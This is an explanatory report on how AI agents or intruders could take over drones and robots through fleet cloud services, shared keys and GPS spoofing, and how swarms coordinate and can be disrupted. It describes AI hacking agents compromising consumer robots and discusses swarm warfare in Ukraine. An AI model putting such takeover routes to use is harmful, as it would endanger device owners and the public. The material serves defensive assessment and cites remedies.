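The robotic arm study is the best evidence so far that an agent can learn to command a machine it has not been told about. This matters for drones because an agent can direct one without knowing how to fly. But the study is weak evidence of how an agent would gain control of a drone, because drones use different hardware and communication links from factories.

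The models in the study managed without engineering documents, so a lack of documentation is a weaker defence than it used to seem. They may still have learned about industrial controllers in training, because manufacturers sell these to thousands of customers and often publish the manuals. Training has probably also covered popular consumer drones and autopilots with public source code. It is less likely to have covered the inner workings of an airliner's flight computers, where an agent would have more to discover and fewer chances to practise.

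An airliner's flight-critical electronics must also be certified before it may carry passengers. The manufacturer has to satisfy the aviation authorities that they are safe, and in particular that no single failure would be catastrophic. Much of this work concerns accidental faults, so a certificate does not prove that the electronics would resist an intruder. Even so, a laboratory full of default passwords is a poor guide to what an intruder would find in an airliner. It is a better guide to consumer drones, which go through much lighter checks.

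Safety interlocks, which stop a machine from moving dangerously whatever command it receives, are harder to compare. The local control setting that kept the motor from starting did a similar job. On the ground, an interlock can often make a machine safe by cutting its power, but a drone that loses power falls. Aircraft therefore need protections that keep them flying, such as limits on where a drone may go or a switch that lets the pilot disconnect an automatic system. Those protections help only if intruders cannot change them from the computer they have broken into, and on a cheap drone one computer may do nearly everything.

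An attacker also needs the link to be open. Factory controllers typically stay connected day and night, so an agent has time to try one route after another. A small drone is switched off most of the time, and many fly for only about half an hour on a battery. If an agent needed 16 minutes after takeoff to reach the controls, about half the flight would be over. An airliner flies for hours, but it has no command link to attack.

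The laboratory results justify a higher estimate for the step of turning access into command when the machines are poorly protected and always connected. They should barely change the estimate for an airliner. Drones that depend on an online management service fall in between, because the service may stay online even while the drones are switched off.

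## Taking over a fleet through its shared services

One flaw in a company's drone management service can expose thousands of drones at once, and an attacker who breaks into the service doesn't have to intercept any of them in flight.

### One drone's link and a whole fleet's service

To hijack a drone through its radio link, an attacker has to be within range while it flies, and gains only that drone. A cloud service works over the internet, so the attacker can be in another country. Owners use these services because one login can schedule flights for hundreds of drones, and anyone who steals that login can schedule them too.

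Some invented figures show why the two risks need separate treatment. Suppose that hijackers have a 1% chance each year of taking over any given drone by radio, independently of the others. An owner with 1,000 drones would lose ten a year on average and would almost never lose as many as 30. Now suppose that the radio links are secure, but the cloud service has a 1% chance each year of a break-in that gives the intruder all 1,000 drones. The average loss is still ten a year, but the owner would lose nothing in most years and the whole fleet in about one year in a hundred. The risks would look equal to someone who compared only the averages, and after a few years without a break-in, the cloud service might look safer.

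Manufacturers often create this second kind of risk by reusing keys across units. A key is a secret number that a machine uses to prove its identity or encrypt messages. If every unit contains the same key, a customer who extracts it from one robot has the key to all the others.

Weak authorisation has a similar effect. Authentication checks who is making a request, while authorisation checks what that person may do. A server that authenticates its customers but never checks who owns which machine will let one customer use another customer's machines.

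Shared software updates are another risk because they keep every unit on the same software, with the same flaws. An intruder who could send out an update might reach the whole fleet. Doing without updates would be worse, though, because the manufacturer can use them to repair every unit within days.

### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

The best-known recent case involves robot vacuum cleaners made by DJI, a company better known for drones. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, and built his own app. About 7,000 robots responded to it. The Verge broke the story in an article that Digitpatrox reproduced as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

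Azdoufal had connected with his own robot's token, a digital key that proved he owned it. According to DroneXL (2026), the server that relayed messages between the robots and DJI had no rule restricting customers to their own devices, so he didn't need anybody else's password. In a demonstration for The Verge, his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers, which brought the total to over 10,000 devices.

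The evidence is strongest for access to data. Azdoufal needed only a serial number to find a robot belonging to a colleague of The Verge's reporter. He could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and the reporter watched an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home appear.

The evidence for video is weaker. Azdoufal opened his own robot's camera feed without its security PIN, and a French technologist who tried a restricted version of the app watched his own robot's feed before pairing the robot with the app. Azdoufal says he could also drive other people's robots and use their cameras and microphones, and that he tested this with a friend. At the demonstration he could do none of these things with the colleague's robot, because DJI had already restricted that access. Remote driving of strangers' robots is therefore an unconfirmed claim, although headlines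 such as Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* present it as established.

DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January and fixed it with automatic updates on February 8 and 10. About half an hour before the demonstration, the company told The Verge that the issue was resolved. It later admitted that the first update had not reached all of its servers. It also told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

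DJI also pointed out that the robots' messages had always been encrypted. DroneXL calls this true but irrelevant, because encryption protects a message on its way to the server, and Azdoufal was reading messages that the server had sent him as a legitimate customer. DJI's statement lists three security certifications that the Romo already held. These did not guarantee that the server checked who owned which robot, though a buyer could reasonably have taken them as a sign that the product was secure.

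DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI paid $30,000 to a researcher it did not name, and that Azdoufal shared the payment email with The Verge. DJI fixed the PIN flaw by late February.

In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) argues that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. The case supports this only in part. Azdoufal is not a security professional, and the AI assistant did work that might otherwise have put him off. But he is a software engineer, and once his app could communicate with the server, he needed no further skill to see the other robots.

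According to The Verge, hackers took control of similar robots, Ecovacs vacuum cleaners, in 2024 and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse.

### DJI's drones

The Romo flaw does not show that anyone could have commanded DJI's drones in the same way. In 2026 the security company OnDefend assessed two models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E. In results that DJI published, it reported "no viable pathways for hijacking or weaponization" and no critical or high-risk findings. DJI has an interest in publicising this, and the result covers only those two models during the period of the tests. OnDefend recommended continued testing of the software and its updates.

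DJI's online services have a worse security record than its aircraft. DroneXL reports that in 2017 the researcher Kevin Finisterre found private keys that DJI's developers had left in public code. The keys gave him access to customers' flight logs, passport scans and driving licences. Check Point Research found a login flaw that could let an attacker take over a user's account on DJI's apps, website or FlightHub, its service for managing drone fleets.

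An attacker who takes over an account can do only what its permissions allow, so an assessor should list what the most powerful account can do. This list may change whenever the manufacturer adds a feature.

### A mower fleet and a humanoid robot

Two other cases come from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security for robots. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of the company's hacking agent, CAI, on three consumer robots. The agent received each product's name but no technical documents. People guided the assessments and intervened for safety when the tests reached the manufacturers' cloud systems. The study lists 38 flaws: nine in a Hookii robot lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and 17 in a HOBOT window-cleaning robot.

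The Hookii mower contained login details shared by the whole fleet. The agent used them to reach the company's message server, whose administrator account still had its default password. The server listed 267 connected mowers, and the researchers confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. They do not report moving anyone else's mower.

The researchers could also read status data from the whole fleet. Each mower reports its position every 30 seconds, without encryption. They found camera images and three-dimensional maps of a garden only on the mower they were testing, so the study doesn't show that they could watch video from the others. The Hookii result is still closer to a fleet takeover than the data from DJI's robots, because the researchers had confirmed access to the channel that carries commands.

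The window cleaner poses the narrower risk. It accepted movement commands from any device within Bluetooth range, which the researchers put at up to about 70 metres. They warn that an attacker could switch off its suction while it was attached to a window. The falling robot could injure someone below, but the attacker would have to be nearby and would affect one robot at a time.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that finding these flaws would once have taken months of specialised research, but they estimate about seven hours for the agent and 33 for human experts. They say the agent's times are not controlled measurements. An outside human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. The agent probably reduced the effort needed, but many of these flaws would have been easy for a specialist to find.

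The company's other case is a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that the manufacturer used the same encryption keys in every unit of several models. Someone within Bluetooth range could use them to take full control of the robot's main computer. The robot also sent status data, including battery level and joint temperatures, to outside servers every five minutes.

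The paper describes the G1 as a covert surveillance device, but the researchers could not confirm that sound or video left the robot. The manufacturer's cloud refused an anonymous login and the researchers chose not to try logging in another way, so they did not demonstrate remote control of the fleet. Because the robots share keys, a method developed on one G1 should work on the next, but the attacker would still have to get close to each robot. A later paper, *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), reports that the attack included remote operation, so a nearby attacker could presumably make the robot move.

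Alias Robotics benefits when people worry about robot security, which is a reason to read its summaries critically. The G1 paper's comparison with other robots lists the G1 as having no built-in secrets, although the shared keys are one of the paper's main findings. Its reports of individual flaws are easier to trust, because a manufacturer can check them. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, declined to check, replying that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers.

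### Steering a drone with false satellite signals

An attacker who can't get into a fleet's service might instead try to mislead the drones' satellite receivers, since that requires no login. GPS World describes an early field demonstration in which a false signal made a drone's receiver report that the aircraft was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards. The same article discusses the American surveillance drone that Iran captured in December 2011. An Iranian engineer claimed that his side had jammed the drone's command link and then fed it false positions, but this explanation remains unconfirmed.

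Forcing a drone down is much easier than steering it to a chosen place. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) tested how much control an attacker could gain using only false satellite signals. They built a signal generator that a person could control in real time and tried it on popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. The drones were still vulnerable, but fully controlling a drone's movements required carefully adjusting the signals as it flew.

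Steering a drone with false satellite positions is difficult because the autopilot responds to each one by moving the drone, which changes the position the attacker needs to fake next. The attacker therefore has to keep track of the real drone throughout. If the drone's other sensors disagree with the satellite position, the autopilot may reject it, start an emergency landing or become unstable. An attacker trying to steer the drone has to avoid all of these outcomes, while one who only wants to disrupt the flight can accept any of them.

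Some drones resist simpler attempts. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) tested a DJI Mavic 2 Pro and found that the pilot's controller displayed the false location but the drone did not accept it. The researchers assumed that DJI had added a countermeasure in a software update, but could not find out what it was. A false location on the controller can still mislead the pilot, much as a false reading can mislead an airliner's crew.

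These methods do not spread through a fleet as a flaw in a cloud service can, because the signals have to reach each drone. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wide-area attack using several synchronised transmitters. This would matter most for swarms, because their members depend on knowing one another's positions.

### What each remedy prevents

When each device has its own key, someone who takes a mower apart still learns its login details, but these identify only that mower and don't expose the rest of the fleet. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call separate keys essential in light of the Hookii case.

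Separate keys would not have prevented the DJI case, because Azdoufal used a valid token for his own robot. The remedy there is per-device authorisation, in which the server checks every request against a record of which account may use which machine. Reading and commanding are best treated as separate permissions, so that a technician who needs battery levels can't also send a drone somewhere. The server could also limit how many drones one account may command at once, which would make a stolen login less useful but would also hinder an operator who has to ground the fleet quickly.

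Signed updates stop outsiders from replacing a machine's software. The manufacturer adds a digital signature to each update, and the machine refuses to install anything without a valid one. The window cleaner lacked this protection and, in testing, accepted arbitrary data as new software. Signing does not help if an intruder steals the manufacturer's signing key or tampers with an update before the company signs it. Sending each update to a small group of machines first would limit the damage, but it would also delay urgent repairs for the rest.

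Limits enforced on board the drone still apply when the cloud service has failed. For example, the flight software can reject a command to enter a prohibited area even if it comes from a valid account. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) explains that manufacturers typically load such restrictions before sale. Temporary restrictions, such as those around a large public event, are harder to enforce if a malicious user or an intruder ignores them. They also have to reach the drone from outside, so the designer should make sure that the channel used to add them can't remove permanent ones.

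Each drone also needs a safe state to enter when it loses its link, and this matters more for a fleet than for a single drone. Shutting down the service may be the quickest way to expel an intruder, but it would disconnect every drone in the air at once. If the drones' lost-link procedure is poor, the operator has to choose between leaving the intruder in control and risking many crashes.

Returning to the takeoff point normally depends on satellite navigation, so an attacker who can also send false signals could interfere with the safe state. A receiver that only detects false signals can warn the autopilot not to trust them, but the drone then has to find its way without satellite navigation. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, proposes a receiver that builds on the satellite-navigation failsafe most drones already have and adds a component that recovers the genuine signal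 and estimates the drone's true position.

### The same attacker against defended robots

In July 2026, Alias Robotics published a test in which Mayoral-Vilches set the company's attacking agent against the Unitree humanoid and the Hookii mower, first undefended and then protected by the Robot Immune System, which the company sells. The system combines a firewall, hardened settings and security logs with an AI agent that watches for intrusions and responds to them.

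With the defence in place, the share of objectives the attacker achieved fell from 79% to 14% on the humanoid and from 75% to 8% on the mower. The attacker never gained control of safety-critical functions on a defended robot. The defence reportedly detected the intrusion in under 8 seconds on the humanoid, which stayed operational, and in under 12 seconds on the mower, which stopped safely.

These differences are large, but the evidence behind them is thin. The company selling the defence ran the tests, and the paper gives percentages without the number of attempts. The caption to its attack timeline calls the defender's actions and timings "illustrative", so the response times may not be measurements from particular runs. The paper also attributes all 38 flaws from the earlier study to the mower, which had nine of them.

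Mayoral-Vilches uses the results to argue that the periodic checks in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are too slow and that AI agents should defend products continuously. The paper also cites 23 contests between attacking and defending agents, in which defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and attackers gained initial access in 28.3%. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, both of which an operator with drones in the air needs.

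The comparison can't show how much the AI defender contributed, because the defended robots received the firewall and hardened settings at the same time. On the humanoid, the defender replaced the keys shared across the fleet, and on the mower it closed a service that accepted connections without a password. The manufacturers could have done both before selling the robots. The test did not include a robot with those repairs and no AI defender, which might have resisted the attacker nearly as well.

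## Making many drones act together

An intruder who controls a fleet's management service can send a hundred drones wherever the service allows, but the drones won't respond to one another unless each one runs software that accounts for its neighbours.

### Three rules for a flock

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer graphics, published a simple way to animate a flock of birds. Each simulated bird keeps its distance from close neighbours, matches their direction and speed, and stays near the group. Many programs that fly drones in formation still combine versions of these three rules.

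The software turns each rule into a velocity, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

velocity = a × separation + b × alignment + c × cohesion

Separation points away from any drone that is too close. Alignment is the average velocity of the neighbours. Cohesion points towards the centre of the group and grows with the distance to it. The weights a, b and c set the priority of each term. Raising a loosens the flock, while raising c tightens it and may bring drones dangerously close together. A flock with a destination also needs a term for reaching it and another for avoiding obstacles.

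The drones can do all this without a central controller. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a loop in which each drone reads its own sensors, exchanges positions and velocities with the others, works out the differences and computes its own next command. If one drone crashes, the others leave it out of the next calculation. A central computer could also coordinate the group, but the whole group would then depend on it.

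A small onboard processor can do the arithmetic, so flocking doesn't need a large AI model. The three rules keep a group together in the air, but they don't determine what the drones look for or which drone does which job. Dividing up the work takes further software, and the groups that Ukraine has used in combat depend on that software more than on flocking.

### Swarms, light shows and salvoes

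In a typical drone light show, a computer calculates every path beforehand, and each drone follows its own using a clock and satellite positioning. The drones can't improvise, though the display may look better coordinated than any real flock. According to Yao and colleagues, GPS jamming caused 46 drones to crash during a show in Hong Kong.

A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots can improvise because the pilots can talk to each other, but this takes a lot of people. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a programmed path.

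In *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion piece on the Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi, Artem Veselov complains that people use "swarm" for any large attack. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, mixed with decoys, but they generally fly assigned routes. He knows of no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses or reorganise an attack in flight, so he calls such an attack a salvo. A simple test for a swarm is whether the remaining drones can take over the job of one that goes down. In a salvo, that job stays undone unless the planners assigned a spare.

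Some weapons fall in between. The Straits Times mentions Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago. Its operators can fire several at once, and the missiles attack targets in order of priority so they don't all strike the same one.

### One wrong position

Flocking software steers each drone partly by the group's average position, so one drone's position error affects the others. Suppose that five drones share their positions and one reports a position 50 m too far east. The average is then 50 ÷ 5 = 10 m too far east. If the cohesion weight is 0.2 per second, this adds 2 m/s of eastward velocity to the commands of the other four drones, even though their own position readings are correct.

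The drones could also collide if they rely on reported positions alone. A neighbour that reports itself 50 m away could be close enough to hit, and the formula would not make the others keep clear.

A designer might use the median, the middle value, instead of the average. Suppose five drones in a line report their positions as 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 m. The average and the median are both 20 m. If the last drone falsely reports 90 m, the average moves to 30 m but the median stays at 20 m. This protection works only while most reports are accurate.

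Yao and colleagues study how such an error spreads. They extend SwarmFuzz, an earlier tool that searches simulated missions for cases in which a false GPS position on one drone makes a different drone collide or stop making progress. They ran 100 missions for each combination of group size and position error, using two well-known flocking programs. No mission had a collision when all the positions were correct.

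The original method found failures in 48.8% of missions with the Vicsek program, which other researchers had already flown on 30 real drones. It found none with the second program, Olfati-Saber. The 2026 version found failures with both:

| Flocking program | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
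| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

Larger swarms were less safe in the simulations, even though averaging reduces the effect of a single error (a 50 m error moves the centre of 50 drones by only 1 m). Yao and colleagues explain that larger swarms are denser, which leaves each drone less room to avoid a collision.

The Vicsek program puts keeping formation ahead of avoiding obstacles, so a drone that tries to stay with a misled neighbour can fly into something it would otherwise have avoided. The Olfati-Saber program puts avoiding obstacles first, but its drones sometimes stop when they are boxed in, and other drones may run into them. In both cases, an investigator who examined only the crashed drones would find that their own positions had been correct.

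The tool tried many disturbances on each mission and counted the mission if any of them worked, so these percentages are not the odds of a successful attack. It also assumed that the attacker knew the planned route and the flocking program. The researchers changed the position readings in software rather than transmitting false signals, and they left out wind. Most importantly, both programs avoided collisions using GPS alone. A drone that can also detect its neighbours with a camera or range sensor has an independent check against false positions, which Yao and colleagues recommend.

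### Members that send false data

A spoofed drone reports a wrong position because it is receiving false navigation signals. An attacker who has compromised a drone may make it send false reports, and the other drones then need a way to determine which members' reports are reliable.

*SwarmRaft* (2025) proposes a way to recover the drones' true positions from their reports and the measured distances between them. In simulated groups of 3 to 17 drones, the method reduced the position error even when nearly half of the group was sending false data. Most of the drones must send true data, so a group needs at least 17 members to tolerate eight false reporters.

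An attacker might get around a majority rule with a Sybil attack, in which one compromised drone sends messages under several identities. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with teams of drones that explore a building and share their maps. Eight drones normally cover 99.8% of the space. When one drone invented eight more that sent crude false data, coverage fell to about 75% on average and 55% in offices, because the real drones skipped rooms that seemed to have been searched already.

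In the simplest defence, each drone compared its teammates' reports with what it later saw itself, and stopped trusting teammates that were often wrong. This brought coverage back above 99%, but many false walls stayed in the maps. A stricter rule removed most of them. Each drone ignored a teammate until it had seen that teammate's body, or until at least two drones it had already seen reported seeing that teammate. With no attacker present, this rule raised the time needed to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds.

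The stricter rule still let false data through when two compromised drones worked together. False alarms were rare, though, with honest drones losing a teammate's trust only twice in 2,350 missions. The simulation assumes that each drone knows its own position, which a false satellite signal would prevent, so the results can't simply be combined with those of Yao and colleagues.

Digital signatures on every message would stop outsiders from faking extra members of the swarm, but they would not protect against a legitimate drone compromised after takeoff. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, therefore argue for checking drones' behaviour throughout the mission. They suggest mixing small test tasks with the real ones to see whether a drone follows instructions.

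Another option is to let the members vote on whom to expel. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small ground robots that had to estimate how much of a floor was white. The robots kept their records in a shared ledger that no single robot could alter, and they expelled any member that appeared on at least half of the voters' lists of suspects. The vote worked better when newcomers had to supply ten valid readings, rather than one, before taking part. It also sometimes expelled honest robots, and robots that lied subtly still made up around a third of the swarm. The system was demonstrated on real robots, which puts it ahead of the other defences here on the scale of evidence, but those robots could stop on the laboratory floor during a vote, and drones in flight may not be able to.

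Votes are less reliable when honest drones imitate each other. *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models drones that tend to adopt their neighbours' answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a target is present. Honest drones can then repeat a falsehood until most of the swarm may be wrong, even though most of its members are honest. When this happened in simulations, the accuracy of majority voting collapsed, while a method that predicts how the falsehood spreads and corrects for it remained nearly 100% accurate. The method needs a good model of the swarm, but its accuracy stayed above 99% when the model's parameters were off by up to 20%.

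These faults can help or hinder an attacker. False data can make someone else's swarm crash or miss part of its task, but none of these experiments let an attacker send the swarm to a chosen place. An attacker who owns a swarm has to worry about the same faults, and probably has less time than a manufacturer to test for them.

### What has flown in the war in Ukraine

The Institute for the Study of War concluded on June 2, 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. In May, one Ukrainian manufacturer had called the homing technology on front-line drones "raw". The institute did find early swarms. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had observed a group of six Russian drones, and Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones of that type a day, in test groups of two to six.

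Ukraine's best-documented swarms use software from the company Swarmer. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical mission with one reconnaissance drone and two carrying explosives. The drones decide among themselves which one will strike and when. If one fails, another takes over its task. A person chooses the area beforehand and authorises the attack once a target has been identified. Ukrainian sources counted over a hundred such missions, usually with three to eight drones, and tests with up to 25. The software reportedly cut the crew for a strike from nine people to three.

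Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, gives a similar account of the human role in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). He says either pilots carry out the attacks by hand, or operators pick the targets and the drones do the rest. The technology, he says, isn't ready to judge whether a target is worth attacking. He dates its first use in combat to April 2024, while The Straits Times puts the first reported success in September 2025. The company may be counting earlier and simpler missions.

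Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, gives its drones less autonomy. The Straits Times reports that the drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until someone orders them to strike targets the operator has identified.

Russia's V2U drone may operate without human control after launch. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in captured V2Us, but found a computer capable of running AI software. They also observed the drones selecting targets independently and coordinating by sight. Bondar infers from the wreckage and behaviour that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Much of the evidence comes from Russia's enemy, but the wreckage is consistent with the observed behaviour.

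The V2U also shows how basic the coordination can be. According to The Straits Times, the drones attack in an order set by the colours of their wings. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and those behind it follow, so one drone's mistake spreads through the group, as in the simulations.

The institute's conclusion needs some revision for single drones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (April 2026) cites figures from the think tank CSIS showing that automatic guidance on the final approach raises a drone's hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It says one such guidance module is already in mass production. But this guidance helps each drone separately and doesn't make them a swarm. The article also cites CSIS as saying that no system on the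 Ukrainian battlefield finds, selects and attacks targets entirely by itself. Some of this evidence is old, including an operation in December 2024, and Bondar's findings on the V2U suggest that this is no longer true of the Russian side.

For swarms, the institute's conclusion has held up better. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who directs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that swarms were in the test phase. The deputy commander-in-chief, Andriy Lebedenko, said the projects were not yet large-scale but massive deployment was possible in the coming years. In August, Veselov wrote in Militarnyi that neither side had yet made swarms work at scale. Defense One's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026), however, credits Ukraine with retaking territory through a combination of air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming. These accounts can all be true if the swarms were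 small and contributed only partly to those gains.

The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells autonomy for individual drones, told AFP that swarms are overrated because they make a good science fiction story. His business gives him a commercial reason to say this, but he has a point, because many independent drones may achieve much of what a swarm would.

### Operation Spiderweb

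The June 2025 raid on Russian air bases is the clearest example of drones having a large effect without acting as a swarm. According to Militarnyi, Ukraine spent 18 months preparing and used 117 drones, which it had placed deep inside Russia. People chose the targets, arranged the transport and kept the plan secret.

In *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) compared the price of 117 drones, about $35,000 at an estimated $300 each, with $7 billion worth of Russian aircraft. He quoted another writer who asked what would prevent other countries from doing the same to their enemies, and concluded that more research is needed on disabling drones. The comparison is a fair warning to anyone who parks expensive aircraft in the open, but $35,000 is far too low as an estimate of what the raid cost because it leaves out a year and a half of work by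 a state at war.

Schneier mentions that an attacker could add swarming. Swarming would have reduced the number of pilots, but the drones would still have had to reach the bases undetected. If an AI system tried to repeat the operation, anyone who moved or stored drones for it might notice the plan and report it. Veselov adds that a single success doesn't give a country a lasting capability, since the enemy learns how the attack worked and adapts.

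### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which tiny autonomous drones hunt down people. He worries that such weapons are scalable. An army needs roughly a million soldiers to use a million rifles, but if weapons need no supervision, a few people could launch as many as they can obtain.

Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, made a more limited claim in a 2020 paper for a US Air Force research centre. He argued that swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction if they are armed and fully autonomous, because they could do great harm and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Swarmer's groups would not meet his definition, because a person authorises the attack.

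Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, replied to the film in IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. He pointed out that for its story to happen, governments would have to mass-produce small drones for mass killing and then fail to keep them from terrorists, the terrorists would have to be capable of a large coordinated attack, and nobody could have an effective defence. He doubted all of these assumptions. But the assumptions are linked, because drones built in huge numbers would be easier to steal.

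Evidence from the war partly supports Russell's point about scalability. Swarmer's software lets fewer people carry out a strike, but the largest group the company has reportedly tested has 25 drones. Russia launches hundreds at once without any swarming, because a drone on a stored route doesn't need a pilot either. Assessors therefore have reason to worry about numbers before true swarms appear. But stored routes only work against stationary targets, and Russell is concerned about weapons that find people by themselves.

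Scharre's case is stronger on logistics. Russia's raids depend on factories that turn out thousands of airframes a month, and a government needed 18 months to prepare Spiderweb, which used 117 drones. Software doesn't remove the need to acquire, store and move the drones. This obstacle will shrink if armies buy so many autonomous drones that they become as easy to get as other military surplus.

Armies near a front line expect drones and have equipment to stop them, but most civilian places have none. Even good counter-drone systems may struggle with many drones at once. The Decoder notes that direct communication between drones makes jamming less effective. But defenders can also try to disrupt the drones' coordination, and a group that loses it may be no more dangerous than the same number of separate drones.

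Calling a drone swarm a weapon of mass destruction matters little under American criminal law, which already counts an ordinary bomb as one, so a single drone can qualify. The label would matter more in treaty talks, where governments might accept a ban on swarms if they had already agreed to put them in the same category as poison gas.

Kallenborn's point about civilians doesn't depend on large numbers of drones, and there is some battlefield evidence for it. Bondar's CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, says that Russia has kept developing and using the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused.

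## Robot birds and birds with brain implants

The drones that attack in groups in Ukraine have propellers and are easy to tell from birds up close. A "cyber crow" might pass for an ordinary bird, which would make it useful for spying. Whether it could also attack people depends mainly on how much it can carry and how precisely its operator can steer it.

### Flapping flight and its costs

A flapping wing has to produce both lift and thrust, whereas an aeroplane's wing only has to produce lift because a propeller or jet supplies the thrust. On the downstroke, a flapping wing pushes air down and backwards, but if it came up at the same angle it would push the machine towards the ground. Birds avoid this by twisting or folding their wings on the way up. A robot needs extra joints or motors to do the same, and its drive has to stop and reverse the wing at the end of every stroke, which uses energy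 and wears out parts. The body also bobs with each beat, which makes it harder to get sharp camera images.

Wind is also a problem for small machines, because they are light and slow. In the 1970s the CIA built the Insectothopter, a spying device the size of a dragonfly and painted to look like one. A gas-driven mechanism beat its wings. The agency abandoned the project because the device was too hard to control in a crosswind.

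The Nano Hummingbird, which the American company AeroVironment unveiled in 2011, performed better. It weighed 19 g, including the battery and a video camera, and could hover, fly sideways and go through a doorway while its pilot watched only the video. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that paid for it, required it to hold its place in a sideways gust of 2 m/s, a light breeze. It could fly for at most 11 minutes and reached about 18 km/h, so it could cover at most about 3.3 km in still air, or half that if it had to come back. A headwind of 5 m/s, which equals its top speed, would keep it from moving forward.

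Larger wings are more efficient. SmartBird, shown by the German automation company Festo in 2011, takes off, flies and lands by itself on a 23-watt motor. It weighs 450 g but has a wingspan of 1.96 m, wider than that of the herring gull it imitates. A machine like this looks convincing at a distance over a harbour but would stand out in a city street.

Some engineers copy only the part of a bird they need. RAVEN, a crow-inspired robot from the Swiss university EPFL, jumps into the air on bird-like legs but then flies with a propeller. There is little reason to build a flapping machine to carry something, since an ordinary drone of the same weight is simpler and steadier. The bird shape is worth these drawbacks only if the machine has to go unnoticed.

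Press reports in 2018 described a Chinese programme called Dove that uses bird-shaped drones to spy on people. On the evidence scale used for the other cases, these reports count as a claim. They are plausible because several organisations had already flown such drones, but batteries and wind would limit Dove's drones as they do other robot birds.

### How an implant steers a bird

Small flapping aircraft still lag behind pigeons in speed, range, energy supply and awareness of their surroundings, according to *Dynamically Controlled Flight Altitudes in Robo-Pigeons via Locus Coeruleus Neurostimulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Some researchers therefore try to steer living pigeons instead.

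A surgeon places thin wires in the bird's brain, and a pack on its back sends small electrical pulses through them. The pulses change the activity of nearby nerve cells, which the bird's own nervous system turns into a movement. The pulses only make a pigeon more likely to turn one way. They do not control individual muscles, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Locomotor-State Dependence of Neuromodulation During Avian Free Flight*.

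Some researchers make the pigeon turn by stimulating brain areas that process touch or fear. For example, the pigeon seems to feel a touch on its right side and turns left to get away from it. Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Grade-control outdoor turning flight of robo-pigeon with quantitative stimulus parameters*, warn that prolonged unpleasant stimulation can harm the bird's physiological responses and make the steering less reliable. They and several other groups now stimulate a region more directly involved in movement.

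### What the pigeon experiments found

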